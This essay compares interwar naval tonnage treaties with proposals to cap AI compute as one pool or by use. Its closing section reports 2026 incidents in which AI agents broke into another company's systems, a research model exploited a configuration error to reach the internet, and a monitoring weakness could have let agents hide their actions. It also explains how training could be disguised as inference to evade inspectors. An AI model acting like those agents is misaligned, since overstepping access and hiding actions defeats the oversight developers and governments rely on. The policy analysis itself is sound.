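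Britain lost more from the change. It had begun building the *Arethusa* class, with six 6-inch guns on 5,220 tons, to have as many cruisers as possible. Its ceiling of 192,200 tons had room for 36 ships of that size but only 21 of the first Town-class ships. The ceiling did not keep British cruiser numbers up, because Britain could not keep building small cruisers while Japan built large ones. The large light cruisers support Cecil's 1927 argument that tonnage limits were not enough, even when set for each category.

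They also support the French complaint about categories. In 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired, Japan replaced the *Mogami* class's guns with 8-inch ones. It had also completed two later cruisers, planned as light ones, with 8-inch guns. Japan then had 18 heavy cruisers, the number the treaty had allowed the United States, instead of the 12 it had allowed Japan. Under a single total, Japan would have had no reason to disguise heavy cruisers as light ones. But it could have built them openly by giving up other ships, which would have been no better for Britain.

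Some Japanese ships were also larger than Japan admitted. According to Hall, the 8-inch cruisers of the *Nachi* and *Atago* classes reportedly exceeded their declared 10,000 tons by about 3,000 each. For the eight ships, this comes to 24,000 tons, or 22 per cent of Japan's heavy cruiser allowance. False figures would have undermined a global tonnage limit just as easily. A limit on the number of ships is harder to cheat because a rival can count the cruisers in a harbour without knowing their tonnage.

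### What France and Italy built without a ceiling

France laid down thirty large destroyers between 1922 and 1932, in five classes of six. They displaced about 2,100 to 2,600 tons each, or some 72,000 tons in all. Part III of the London treaty classed surface warships above 1,850 tons as cruisers, so if France had joined that part, these ships would have counted against its light-cruiser allowance. Their total tonnage was about half the light-cruiser tonnage the treaty allowed the United States.

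Italy responded with twelve large destroyers, the *Navigatori* class. In 1928 it also laid down four very fast light cruisers of about 5,000 tons to hunt the French ships. Cecil had predicted this competition if states could build whichever small ships they liked.

France was also building 31 ocean-going submarines of the *Redoutable* class, at about 1,400 tons each. They came to 43,000 tons, four fifths of Britain's total submarine allowance. France also had *Surcouf*, a submarine of 2,880 tons with two 8-inch guns. Hall notes that the French submarine force exceeded the British one, and that Britain chose not to use the escalator clause in response because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan.

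The building record fits Briand's claim that France wanted small ships. The Washington treaty let France begin replacing battleships in 1927, years before Britain or the United States could, but France did not lay one down until December 1932. By then Germany was building the *Deutschland* class, and France wanted a ship to counter it. The *Redoutable* class submarines fit less well with his claim that French ships were for defence, since they could cross an ocean and attack trade far from France.

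There was little sign of the surprise that worried Britain. France laid down one heavy cruiser every year from 1924 to 1929 and voted money for its other ships in annual programmes that its neighbours could read.

### No major navy ever had a single total

The Washington and London treaties set a separate total for each type of ship they covered, so none of the five powers ever built under a global limit. France and Italy, the main supporters of a global limit, had no limit on the tonnage of their smaller ships.

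Germany might look like an exception, because British officials described the limit in the Versailles peace treaty as 108,000 tons. But the treaty limited German ships by number and type. Naval Gazing lists six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. With the maximum sizes that the treaty set for new ships, these add up to the British figure:

(6 × 10,000) + (6 × 6,000) + (12 × 800) + (12 × 200) = 108,000 tons

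Germany could not give up a cruiser to build more destroyers. This was almost exactly the kind of limit that Cecil wanted for everyone, and Germany responded by making each ship as powerful as it could. The "pocket battleships" of the *Deutschland* class were officially 10,000 tons but had 11-inch guns, while heavy cruisers had 8-inch guns. They alarmed France, even though Germany kept to the limit on numbers until Hitler's government ignored it.

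Nobody tried a global limit, so the shipbuilding record cannot show whether it would have led to sudden changes in fleets. France came closest to trying one, because its budget limited its navy's total cost and it could divide the money among ship types as it liked. The French mix of ships stayed fairly steady, which is mild evidence against the British fear. But France did not face a new enemy at sea in the 1920s, and a state is most likely to rearrange its fleet when it faces one.

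### The Franco-Italian talks and the Disarmament Conference

After the London conference, Britain tried to bring France and Italy into the system. Late in 1930 the Italian delegate, Rosso, told the American delegate that the Italian navy would insist on building as much new tonnage as France, according to the American's telegram (Gibson, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation on the Preparatory Commission (Gibson)*). Rosso was willing to let each country announce its own programme, but he did not want to state the level each fleet would reach in 1936, because that would show Italy to be inferior.

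He therefore planned to recommend dividing the Italian tonnage differently among ship types, "in order to make comparison as difficult as possible". Cecil had wanted categories because they made every navy's strength plain, whereas Rosso wanted to obscure the comparison to help reach an agreement. His government could then claim equality at home while France kept its lead until 1936. This supports the earlier inference that Italy favoured a single total because it could match France's figure without matching its ships.

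British ministers announced an agreement on 1 March 1931 that set terms for each type of ship. It would have let France keep about 82,000 tons of submarines, not far below the 90,000 it had demanded at Washington. The agreement collapsed within weeks. France claimed the right to lay down ships in 1935 and 1936 to replace others that would wear out after 1936, and Britain and Italy said the terms did not allow this. France had by then accepted separate figures for each type, and the quarrel was about how large its lead over Italy would be once the agreement ended.

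The Disarmament Conference finally opened at Geneva in February 1932. It had the commission's blank tables to consider, and soon many other proposals as well. The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932) lists a Turkish plan to give every country the same maximum for its land, sea and air forces within ten years. Italy also wanted equality, at the lowest possible level. China wanted each country's allowance to reflect its territory, population and coastline.

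Several governments proposed to abolish offensive weapons, and Japan applied the idea to ships. Its delegate, Vice-Admiral Osami Nagano, wanted to scrap aircraft carriers and long-range submarines but keep short-range submarines for coastal defence, according to Time's *International Japanese Plan*. This would in effect have set a ceiling of zero for the types that could reach Japan from a distance. A proposal that the League of Nations (1932) printed in April would have cut battleships to 25,000 tons and abolished carriers. It would have abolished carriers only if the conference also agreed to ban flight decks on other warships, since a navy could otherwise have built a carrier and called it a cruiser.

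Germany left the Geneva disarmament conference in October 1933. In January 1934 the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, wrote that political differences had been too great for useful discussion in its main commission, and the commission met for the last time that June (League of Nations). Hall thinks the conference's failure made it virtually impossible to save the naval treaties.

### Japan's common upper limit

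The London treaty would expire at the end of 1936, but the Washington treaty would continue after that unless one of the powers gave two years' notice to end it. In September 1934, according to a telegram in State Department records, Japan's foreign minister suggested that no power should increase its total tonnage beyond what it had on 1 January 1937. He said that Japan did not intend to build a navy as large as the British or American one.

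This set each country's global limit at the size of its existing fleet. It would have roughly preserved the differences between the navies, but basing the limit on a date more than two years away gave every country a reason to build quickly until then.

A month later, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto took a very different plan to London. He told reporters that Japan would replace the ratio system with global tonnage and equal rights for all, whatever the length of a country's coastline or sea routes (*Naval Parleys*). The World War II Multimedia Database dates the formal demand to 24 October. Japan wanted a "common upper limit" for all the treaty navies and cuts in offensive ships, especially battleships and aircraft carriers.

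In the notation used earlier, with T now the same number for every power, the rule was:

Σ xᵢ ≤ T

Japan's proposal revived the French rule of limiting total tonnage, but for a different purpose. Briand had wanted each power's total to suit its needs, whereas Yamamoto wanted the same total for powers with very different needs. Japan also proposed cuts in battleships and carriers, which would have restricted how a power could divide its total. Powers would have chosen freely among the ships Japan called defensive, with strict limits on the rest.

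The proposal would have greatly changed the balance. Hall quotes a British estimate from 1935 that the Japanese fleet was 64 per cent as large as the British one. If T equalled the size of the British fleet, Japan could have enlarged its fleet by 56 per cent. The Japanese preferred a level slightly below the size of their own fleet, which would have required Britain to scrap more than a third of its fleet.

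Japan was willing to let Britain exceed the limit because of its wider responsibilities, but insisted on equality with the United States. Norman Davis, the American delegate, refused. United Press Association's *Naval Talks in London* also reported that the British and Americans could not reconcile a single limit with different defence needs, or agree on which ships were offensive. Disagreement over offensive ships would have made a treaty hard to write, but the dispute over a single limit was what prevented one. The Americans thought that an equal Japanese fleet would leave them unable to defend the Philippines, and they could afford to outbuild Japan if the treaties ended.

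Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington treaty, so the treaty would expire for all five powers at the end of 1936.

### The Anglo-German agreement

Hitler's government was already breaking the Versailles limits, and Britain wanted an agreement before Germany announced a larger fleet on its own. The two governments exchanged notes on 18 June 1935, and the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) sets out the terms.

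Germany's total tonnage could never exceed 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's combined tonnage. The same percentage applied to each type of ship, though Germany could vary it. If a future general treaty allowed variations, Germany would follow that treaty and offset any increase in one type with an equal reduction in others. If no such treaty existed, Germany needed British agreement to vary the percentage.

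If Bᵢ is the Commonwealth's tonnage in a type and Gᵢ is Germany's, the basic rule was:

Σ Gᵢ ≤ 0.35 × Σ Bᵢ, and Gᵢ ≤ 0.35 × Bᵢ for every i except submarines

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 combined global and category limits, with a right to transfer tonnage between categories on terms the two governments would negotiate. It was also the first of these agreements to cap a whole fleet's tonnage. The cap was not fixed, however, because every 100 tons Britain added entitled Germany to another 35.

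Submarines had their own rule. Germany could have as many tons of them as the Commonwealth, but promised to stay at 45 per cent unless it decided that circumstances required more. It would then have to give notice and hold a "friendly discussion", but it did not need British consent. With the British submarine limit of 1930, the figures would be:

| German share of British submarine tonnage | Submarines (tons) | Extra tonnage to take from other types |
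|---|---|---|
| 35 per cent | 18,445 | 0 |
| 45 per cent | 23,715 | 5,270 |
| 100 per cent | 52,700 | 34,255 |

In 1930 Britain had refused to let anyone transfer tonnage into submarines, the type of ship that had nearly defeated it in the First World War, but it now gave Germany that right. A final provision allowed small adjustments where 35 per cent of a British figure did not divide evenly into whole ships, a problem that had troubled small navies in 1930.

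The British agreed within two days of the start of talks to a German fleet 35 per cent the size of their own. Admiral Chatfield, the head of the navy, argued that Germany would build to that level anyway, and that the figure was tolerable. With Japan at 64 per cent, the German and Japanese fleets together would equal 99 per cent of the British fleet.

British officials had hoped the agreement would slow German building, but two weeks later they learned that Germany planned to begin three capital ships, an aircraft carrier, three heavy cruisers and 40 submarines between 1934 and 1936, and to reach the full 35 per cent by 1942. The full 35 per cent was roughly 400,000 tons, nearly four times the Versailles limit.

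The first German submarines also weakened the argument that building time prevents surprise. Germany disclosed in April 1935 that it would build twelve boats of 250 tons. It launched the first on 15 June, and all twelve were in service by the end of the summer. The British naval attaché in Berlin was right not to believe that anyone could build a submarine in two months. Germany had prepared the parts beforehand in secret. A rival that needed two years to build a destroyer could not have responded in time. A ceiling on submarines would not have prevented a surprise that came from secrecy, since Versailles had already banned Germany from having any.

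In December 1938 Germany claimed its right to full equality with Britain in submarines. The following April it ended the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, arguing that a British policy of "encirclement" had removed its basis (German Government). The German fleet was still well below 35 per cent of Britain's total tonnage, so that limit had never restricted it.

### Why the 1936 treaty gave up totals

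Britain had already begun looking for a substitute for ratios. It proposed that each power declare the ships it intended to build over the next several years. This resembled the French compromise of 1927, which Britain had rejected. Britain now hoped to limit numbers without stating in writing that one navy was inferior to another.

France would accept only annual notice. The Anglo-German agreement had angered the French because Britain had approved a breach of the Versailles treaty without their consent. They refused to discuss naval matters for about six months and announced they would build to keep their lead over Germany. Japan rejected the British scheme in October 1935 and said it would not discuss the size of ships until it had equality in total tonnage.

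The General Board in Washington still hoped to keep numerical limits. It devised a formula for moving tonnage between types that counted three tons of destroyers as equal in defensive value to one ton of submarines. Such a formula could have corrected the main weakness of a global total, which is that it treats all tons alike. But every navy would have wanted a different exchange rate, and the conference never got far enough to debate one. President Roosevelt agreed that if Japan left, limits on the size of ships would be an acceptable second best.

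The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan again demanded the common upper limit, found no support and left on 15 January 1936. The remaining delegations stopped trying to limit total tonnage and negotiated limits on individual ships.

| Type of ship | Earlier maximum | Maximum in the 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns |
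| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons | 23,000 tons |
| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |

The 14-inch limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. The treaty also banned capital ships below 17,500 tons, so that no navy could build another heavy cruiser by classifying it as a battleship. Each signatory had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year, along with details of each ship's design.

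Limits on ship size, such as a maximum of 8,000 tons for a cruiser, were easier to accept than a 5:5:3 ratio because they were the same for every navy and did not rank one below two others. They were still not easy to negotiate. France wanted battleships cut to 28,000 tons, and its ambassador in Washington said every naval delegation except the American one had agreed (State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*). The United States refused, as it had before, because it expected to fight in the Pacific.

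On 25 March 1936, only Britain, most of its Dominions, the United States and France signed the treaty. Italy stayed out because the League had imposed sanctions on it for invading Abyssinia. France hesitated to sign without Italy, but agreed after hearing that Britain and the United States might sign with Germany instead. Davis told the American Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that the absence of Japan and Italy and the lack of any reduction in total tonnage were "regrettable but unavoidable omissions".

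The 1936 treaty still defined the ship types and gave each a standard lifetime, now 26 years for a battleship (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). But it no longer set tonnage totals, so a navy could build a new ship and keep the old one.

The size limits did not last long either, because a signatory could exceed them if a non-signatory did. Japan refused to accept them and in 1937 laid down *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons. In 1938 the signatories raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

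### The form of the limit and the political breakdown

The choice between global and category limits had little to do with the end of the treaties. Japan wanted equality with the United States, Germany wanted to escape Versailles, and Italy resented the sanctions. France would not accept an agreement that recognised German rearmament. None of these governments would have changed its mind if tonnage had been limited differently. Germany said it preferred category limits, and Japan asked for a global total but still left when it could not get equality.

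Separate limits may have added slightly to Japanese resentment by giving the navy more figures to object to. In March 1930 a Tokyo newspaper reported that the chief of the Naval Staff accepted that there was virtual agreement on an overall Japanese share of about 70 per cent of American auxiliary tonnage. He objected to having only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and to a gap in submarine building (Castle, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*). Under a single total, Japan could have built the heavy cruisers and submarines he wanted by giving up other ships. By 1934, however, Japan would no longer accept a 70 per cent ratio, either overall or in any category.

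The form of the limit had a much clearer effect on the ships themselves. Navies built heavy cruisers at the Washington maximum, then light cruisers with as many 6-inch guns as would fit, and Germany built a small battleship around a limit of 10,000 tons. These designs followed from the thresholds the treaties set, and most appeared while the treaties were still in force.

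## Should AI compute be capped as one pool or by use?

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. They fear that more capable models could help people make weapons or escape human control. Compute is convenient to limit because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A treaty could give each state one pool of compute to divide as it liked, as global tonnage would have done for ships, or set a separate ceiling for each use.

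The proposals measure compute in two units. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations that go into a model, and FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs such operations.

### Four uses for the same chips

Pre-training is the first stage of making a model. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it has learned general patterns from a very large amount of data. Post-training is any later training of the same model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well.

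Developers also need compute for research experiments, such as small trial runs of a new training method. Finally, they need it for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

The definitions of pre-training and post-training here follow *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. It has no compute allowance specifically for experiments, but would restrict some research by law, however little compute the research needed.

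Setting a compute ceiling for each use requires knowing how much compute that use takes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the compute requirements of different AI activities as an open research question. Governments might therefore have to negotiate ceilings without knowing which activities those ceilings would allow.

### What the proposals limit

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four concentrate on verification and leave the limits open, while the other four set numerical limits.

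The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Runs between 10²² FLOP and those limits would need approval and monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two proposals with figures are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Both would prohibit runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵. The first would also limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the second to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

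The last column of the table gives the nearest naval equivalent. These comparisons are added here and do not come from the proposals.

| What the limit covers | Prohibited above | Nearest naval equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Maximum size of a ship |
| Operations in one post-training run | 10²³ FLOP | Limit on rebuilding an existing ship |
| Processing speed | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Limit on the size of a shipyard |
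| A state's total stock of chips | No figure | Global tonnage |
| A state's compute for each use | No figure | Category limits |

None of the limits in the comparison caps a state's total stock. The closest are the caps on chip production in two of the proposals. Under the draft treaty, a council led by the United States and China could limit the number of AI chips made each year, to stop states from stockpiling them. Chips last only a few years, so a production limit would eventually limit the stock. If they lasted four years, for example, production of 25,000 a year would support a stock of 100,000. But the draft does not allocate the annual total among states, and doing so would raise the same question of ratios that France and Italy disagreed over.

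*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes prohibiting AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The cap is "global" because it applies worldwide, but it limits each system, not the total compute a country may own.

Researchers also disagree about which compute should count toward a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some count only pre-training, while others would include post-training and inference.

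### A worked example

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is close to the speed of an H100, a chip made by NVIDIA that several proposals use as a unit. Suppose also that the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed on average. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use this figure to illustrate training, although companies rarely publish the real numbers. In a day, the state can perform:

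100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table shows how long a training run would take with the whole pool, a fifth of it or a tenth of it, assuming the chips' connections are fast enough for them to work together.

| Chips | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 20,000 | 1½ days | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |

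If a treaty caps all of the state's chips as one pool, the state can put every chip into training and finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. If the treaty allows only 20,000 chips for training, the same run takes two weeks. A ceiling on training chips therefore slows a run of this size but does not prevent it. In a year, the 20,000 chips could complete 25 such runs.

A transfer clause would make little difference by itself. If the state could raise its training allowance by 10 per cent, as the London treaty allowed for destroyers and light cruisers, it would have 22,000 training chips, and the run would take about 13 days instead of 14½.

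### A threshold for each run is a limit on the single ship

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would prevent the state from training a larger model, but it could still use all its chips to complete about 1,260 runs of that size in a year. The limit is therefore qualitative, like the Washington treaty's 10,000-ton limit for a single cruiser, and unlike either global or category tonnage limits.

Scher and colleagues' comparison to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 supports this reading. That treaty also applied its limit to each explosion separately, capping every underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons.

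They also cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have, because it made navies scrap dozens of battleships and battlecruisers. This comparison fits less well, since navies scrapped those ships because they weren't on the treaty's list of ships each power could keep, not because they were individually too large. The treaty is a better precedent for capping a state's stock of chips than for limiting each training run.

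The naval record suggests that developers would train models just below the threshold, as navies built cruisers just below 10,000 tons. Developers might then improve a permitted model with further training, much as Japan rearmed the *Mogami* class. The separate limit on post-training addresses this problem, but a treaty would still have to specify whether ten successive runs on one model count as one run or ten.

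Like the 1936 limits on ship size, a common threshold gives every state the same rule without ranking them. An agreement on total stocks would face very unequal starting points. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage over China in total compute at roughly 10 to 1. A common limit equal to China's stock would require the United States to give up about nine tenths of its compute, while one equal to the American stock would let China expand tenfold. Japan's demand for a common upper limit caused the same difficulty in 1934, when the gap between the fleets was much smaller.

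### The case for one pool

A single cap on total compute is simpler to check than limits by use. Inspectors need to know how many chips a state has and how fast they are, but not what the chips are used for. Governments could keep their military work secret, and companies could protect their customers' data.

A pool also lets states with different needs divide their compute differently. One state might want to use most of its chips to serve users, while another might need them to train models for medicine or weather forecasting. Neither would have to ask permission when its needs changed. Briand made the same argument for the French navy, which wanted submarines.

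The reply to Briand also applies here. A state's choice affects other states if it can put the whole pool into the activity they fear. In the example, moving the other 80,000 chips into training cuts the time for a large run from two weeks to three days. A pool small enough to prevent a run of 10²⁵ FLOP altogether would leave little compute for ordinary services.

Counting chips is also hard, and deeper cuts require a more accurate count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If a treaty halved the world's stock but missed a million chips, the actual stock would exceed the limit by about 10 per cent. If it cut the stock to a tenth and missed the same number, the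 excess would be about 50 per cent.

Chips also differ in quality. The usual method weights each chip by its performance, but Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory and the connections between chips affect training too. States would have reason to argue for weights that favoured their own chips.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, goes further and claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That claim is too strong, because inspectors can count chips and developers can count operations, and tonnage was an imperfect measure too. But the commentary is right that the measure is less stable for AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and the usefulness of a ton of cruiser did not grow that fast. At that rate, a model that once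 took 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, and the state in the example could train it in eight hours.

This problem affects every limit on compute, including limits by use. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when models reach a given standard with less compute. The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Naval negotiators never had to consider banning improvements in ship design to keep the fighting value of a ton constant.

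### The case for limits by use

A limit on training restricts the development of more capable models. It lets hospitals, schools and companies keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips instead of destroying them for this reason. They would also let the treaty's technical body approve exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

This argument for separate limits is better than most of Britain's, which often reflected the needs of its own navy. Some uses of AI seem more dangerous than others, no matter who has the chips.

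But the uses are connected, because a model can perform better when it has more compute to work through a user's request, even if its parameters don't change. Barnett and Scher list the size of this effect as another open question. If the gains are large, a treaty that limits only training will push developers to put more compute into answering requests as a close substitute, as the Anglo-French compromise would have pushed navies towards small cruisers.

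Running a model can also be dangerous in itself. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research. They warned that once models could do so, or could cause a catastrophe when run, a treaty would need to control inference as well as training. The 2026 incidents described below involved less serious harm, but they have already made it hard to treat inference as the safe category.

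### Chips change use faster than ships change type

The naval comparison is weakest on how fast equipment can change use. A cruiser took years to build and usually remained a cruiser, but a chip used to answer questions in the morning may be able to train a model in the afternoon. A state can therefore keep to its limits on each use for a year, break them for three days and then comply again.

Submarines took long enough to build that a rival navy had about a year's warning of new ones. A rival would have between three days and two weeks' warning of the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, unless inspectors noticed the preparations. A year's notice, such as France offered in 1927, would help only if the state gave it honestly.

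The rival could switch its own chips to training just as quickly, so it could answer one training run with another within days. That could help preserve the balance between the two states, but the draft treaty is meant to stop superintelligence from appearing anywhere, even once. If that danger is real, a second training run would add to it rather than offset the first, whereas destroyers could partly offset submarines.

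Governments could make chips more like ships by limiting what each cluster can do. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. The draft treaty would let inspectors require slow connections in a facility that only serves users. Its owner would then have to rewire it before a large training run, and inspectors could look for the new cables. It is uncertain how long this protection would last. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that limits are becoming harder to maintain as methods for training over slow connections improve. The draft treaty would restrict research into some of these methods.

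Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, even when the hardware stays the same. The model produces many attempts at a task, which is inference. The developer scores them and uses the results to change the model's parameters, which is training. Suppose three quarters of the operations go into producing attempts. If a post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP counted only the changes to the parameters, it would permit 4 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning in total. If the limit also counted the attempts, inspectors would have to find out which ones the developer later used for training, including any that came from chips assigned to serving users.

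Cruisers and destroyers also had overlapping duties, but they could be classified without knowing how they were being used.

### Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

Inspectors can look for differences in power consumption, network traffic and how chips use memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At the same error rate elsewhere, it would misclassify 500 of every 10,000 jobs.

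That result came from a cooperative setting, and the software only had to distinguish AI training from other computing. Verifying a treaty would also require distinguishing training from AI inference, in a state that might be trying to hide the training. Ansari found no systematic test of the method against deliberate evasion, and notes that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers.

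Scher and Thiergart describe one way to evade it. If training normally achieves 40 per cent of a chip's top speed and inference 20 per cent, a state can slow its training to 20 per cent to make it look like inference. The run then takes twice as long, which they think a determined state might accept. In the example, the 80,000 chips outside the training allowance could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week at that speed. Network traffic might still reveal the run, but chip utilisation would not. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether classifiers would work for an international agreement. They suggest a stricter version in which inspectors record the normal pattern of each permitted job and check that the chips stay close to it.

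Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare every job, then rerun some of them to check that the results match. Another method is to build meters into the chips to count operations. H100 chips already have counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them a weak defence against an owner who wants to cheat. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate he cites, and another four years to become widespread enough.

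Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about facilities that inspectors can already enter. They expect a combination of cameras, measurements and repeated jobs to be enough, because inspectors can cut the power if doubts remain. The draft treaty would likewise require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. A limit by use would then become a limit on the number of working chips. Ordinary services would lose chips if inspectors couldn't verify their use, although sparing such services was the main reason for separating the uses.

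Hidden chips are a problem for either kind of limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips if nobody tries to conceal them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state tries to hide its facilities, they cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In the example, 10,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in three days.

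Capping compute by use requires everything that capping it as one pool does, because inspectors must find the chips before they can monitor them. It also requires a reliable way to observe what the chips do. The better choice for a treaty aimed at dangerous models is probably a limit on each training run, with a looser cap on total chips in case monitoring fails. The looser cap would limit how much a state could do in the days before others discovered a violation, though it would not prevent one. The draft treaty's optional limit on chip production brings it close to this combination.

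### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some uses of compute and continued others. Their pauses are the closest thing to a practical test of limits by use, although no treaty required them and neither company was trying to balance its compute against a rival's.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, models that can carry out tasks with software tools, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. In its research clusters, it also stopped running its most advanced models on jobs that could execute code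 or use tools with internet access. It later resumed some of these jobs after checking them individually.

Anthropic described a similar step in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

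A second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed without internet access.

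These measures support the claim that a developer can stop a risky activity without shutting down everything else. OpenAI stopped large reinforcement-learning runs but allowed small ones, and it distinguished inference with tools from inference without them. But a treaty that divided compute only into pre-training, post-training, experiments and serving users would not have covered either distinction. The reported measures also did not cap OpenAI's total compute, so the company could have moved idle chips to other work.

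OpenAI could make such fine distinctions because it controlled its own systems and knew what each job was for. Even so, Help Net Security reports that the company's expanded monitoring added about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covered. If the state in the example had to fit similar monitoring into its 80,000 other chips, about 13,000 of them would be used only for monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring checks for theft, sabotage and other harmful behaviour by a model, so a treaty would still need a separate way to tell training from inference.

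The monitoring also had gaps. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In 1927, Britain and the United States were willing to rely on good faith about ships that anyone could see in a harbour. A foreign government would have much less evidence if it had to rely on a company's account of what its chips were doing.
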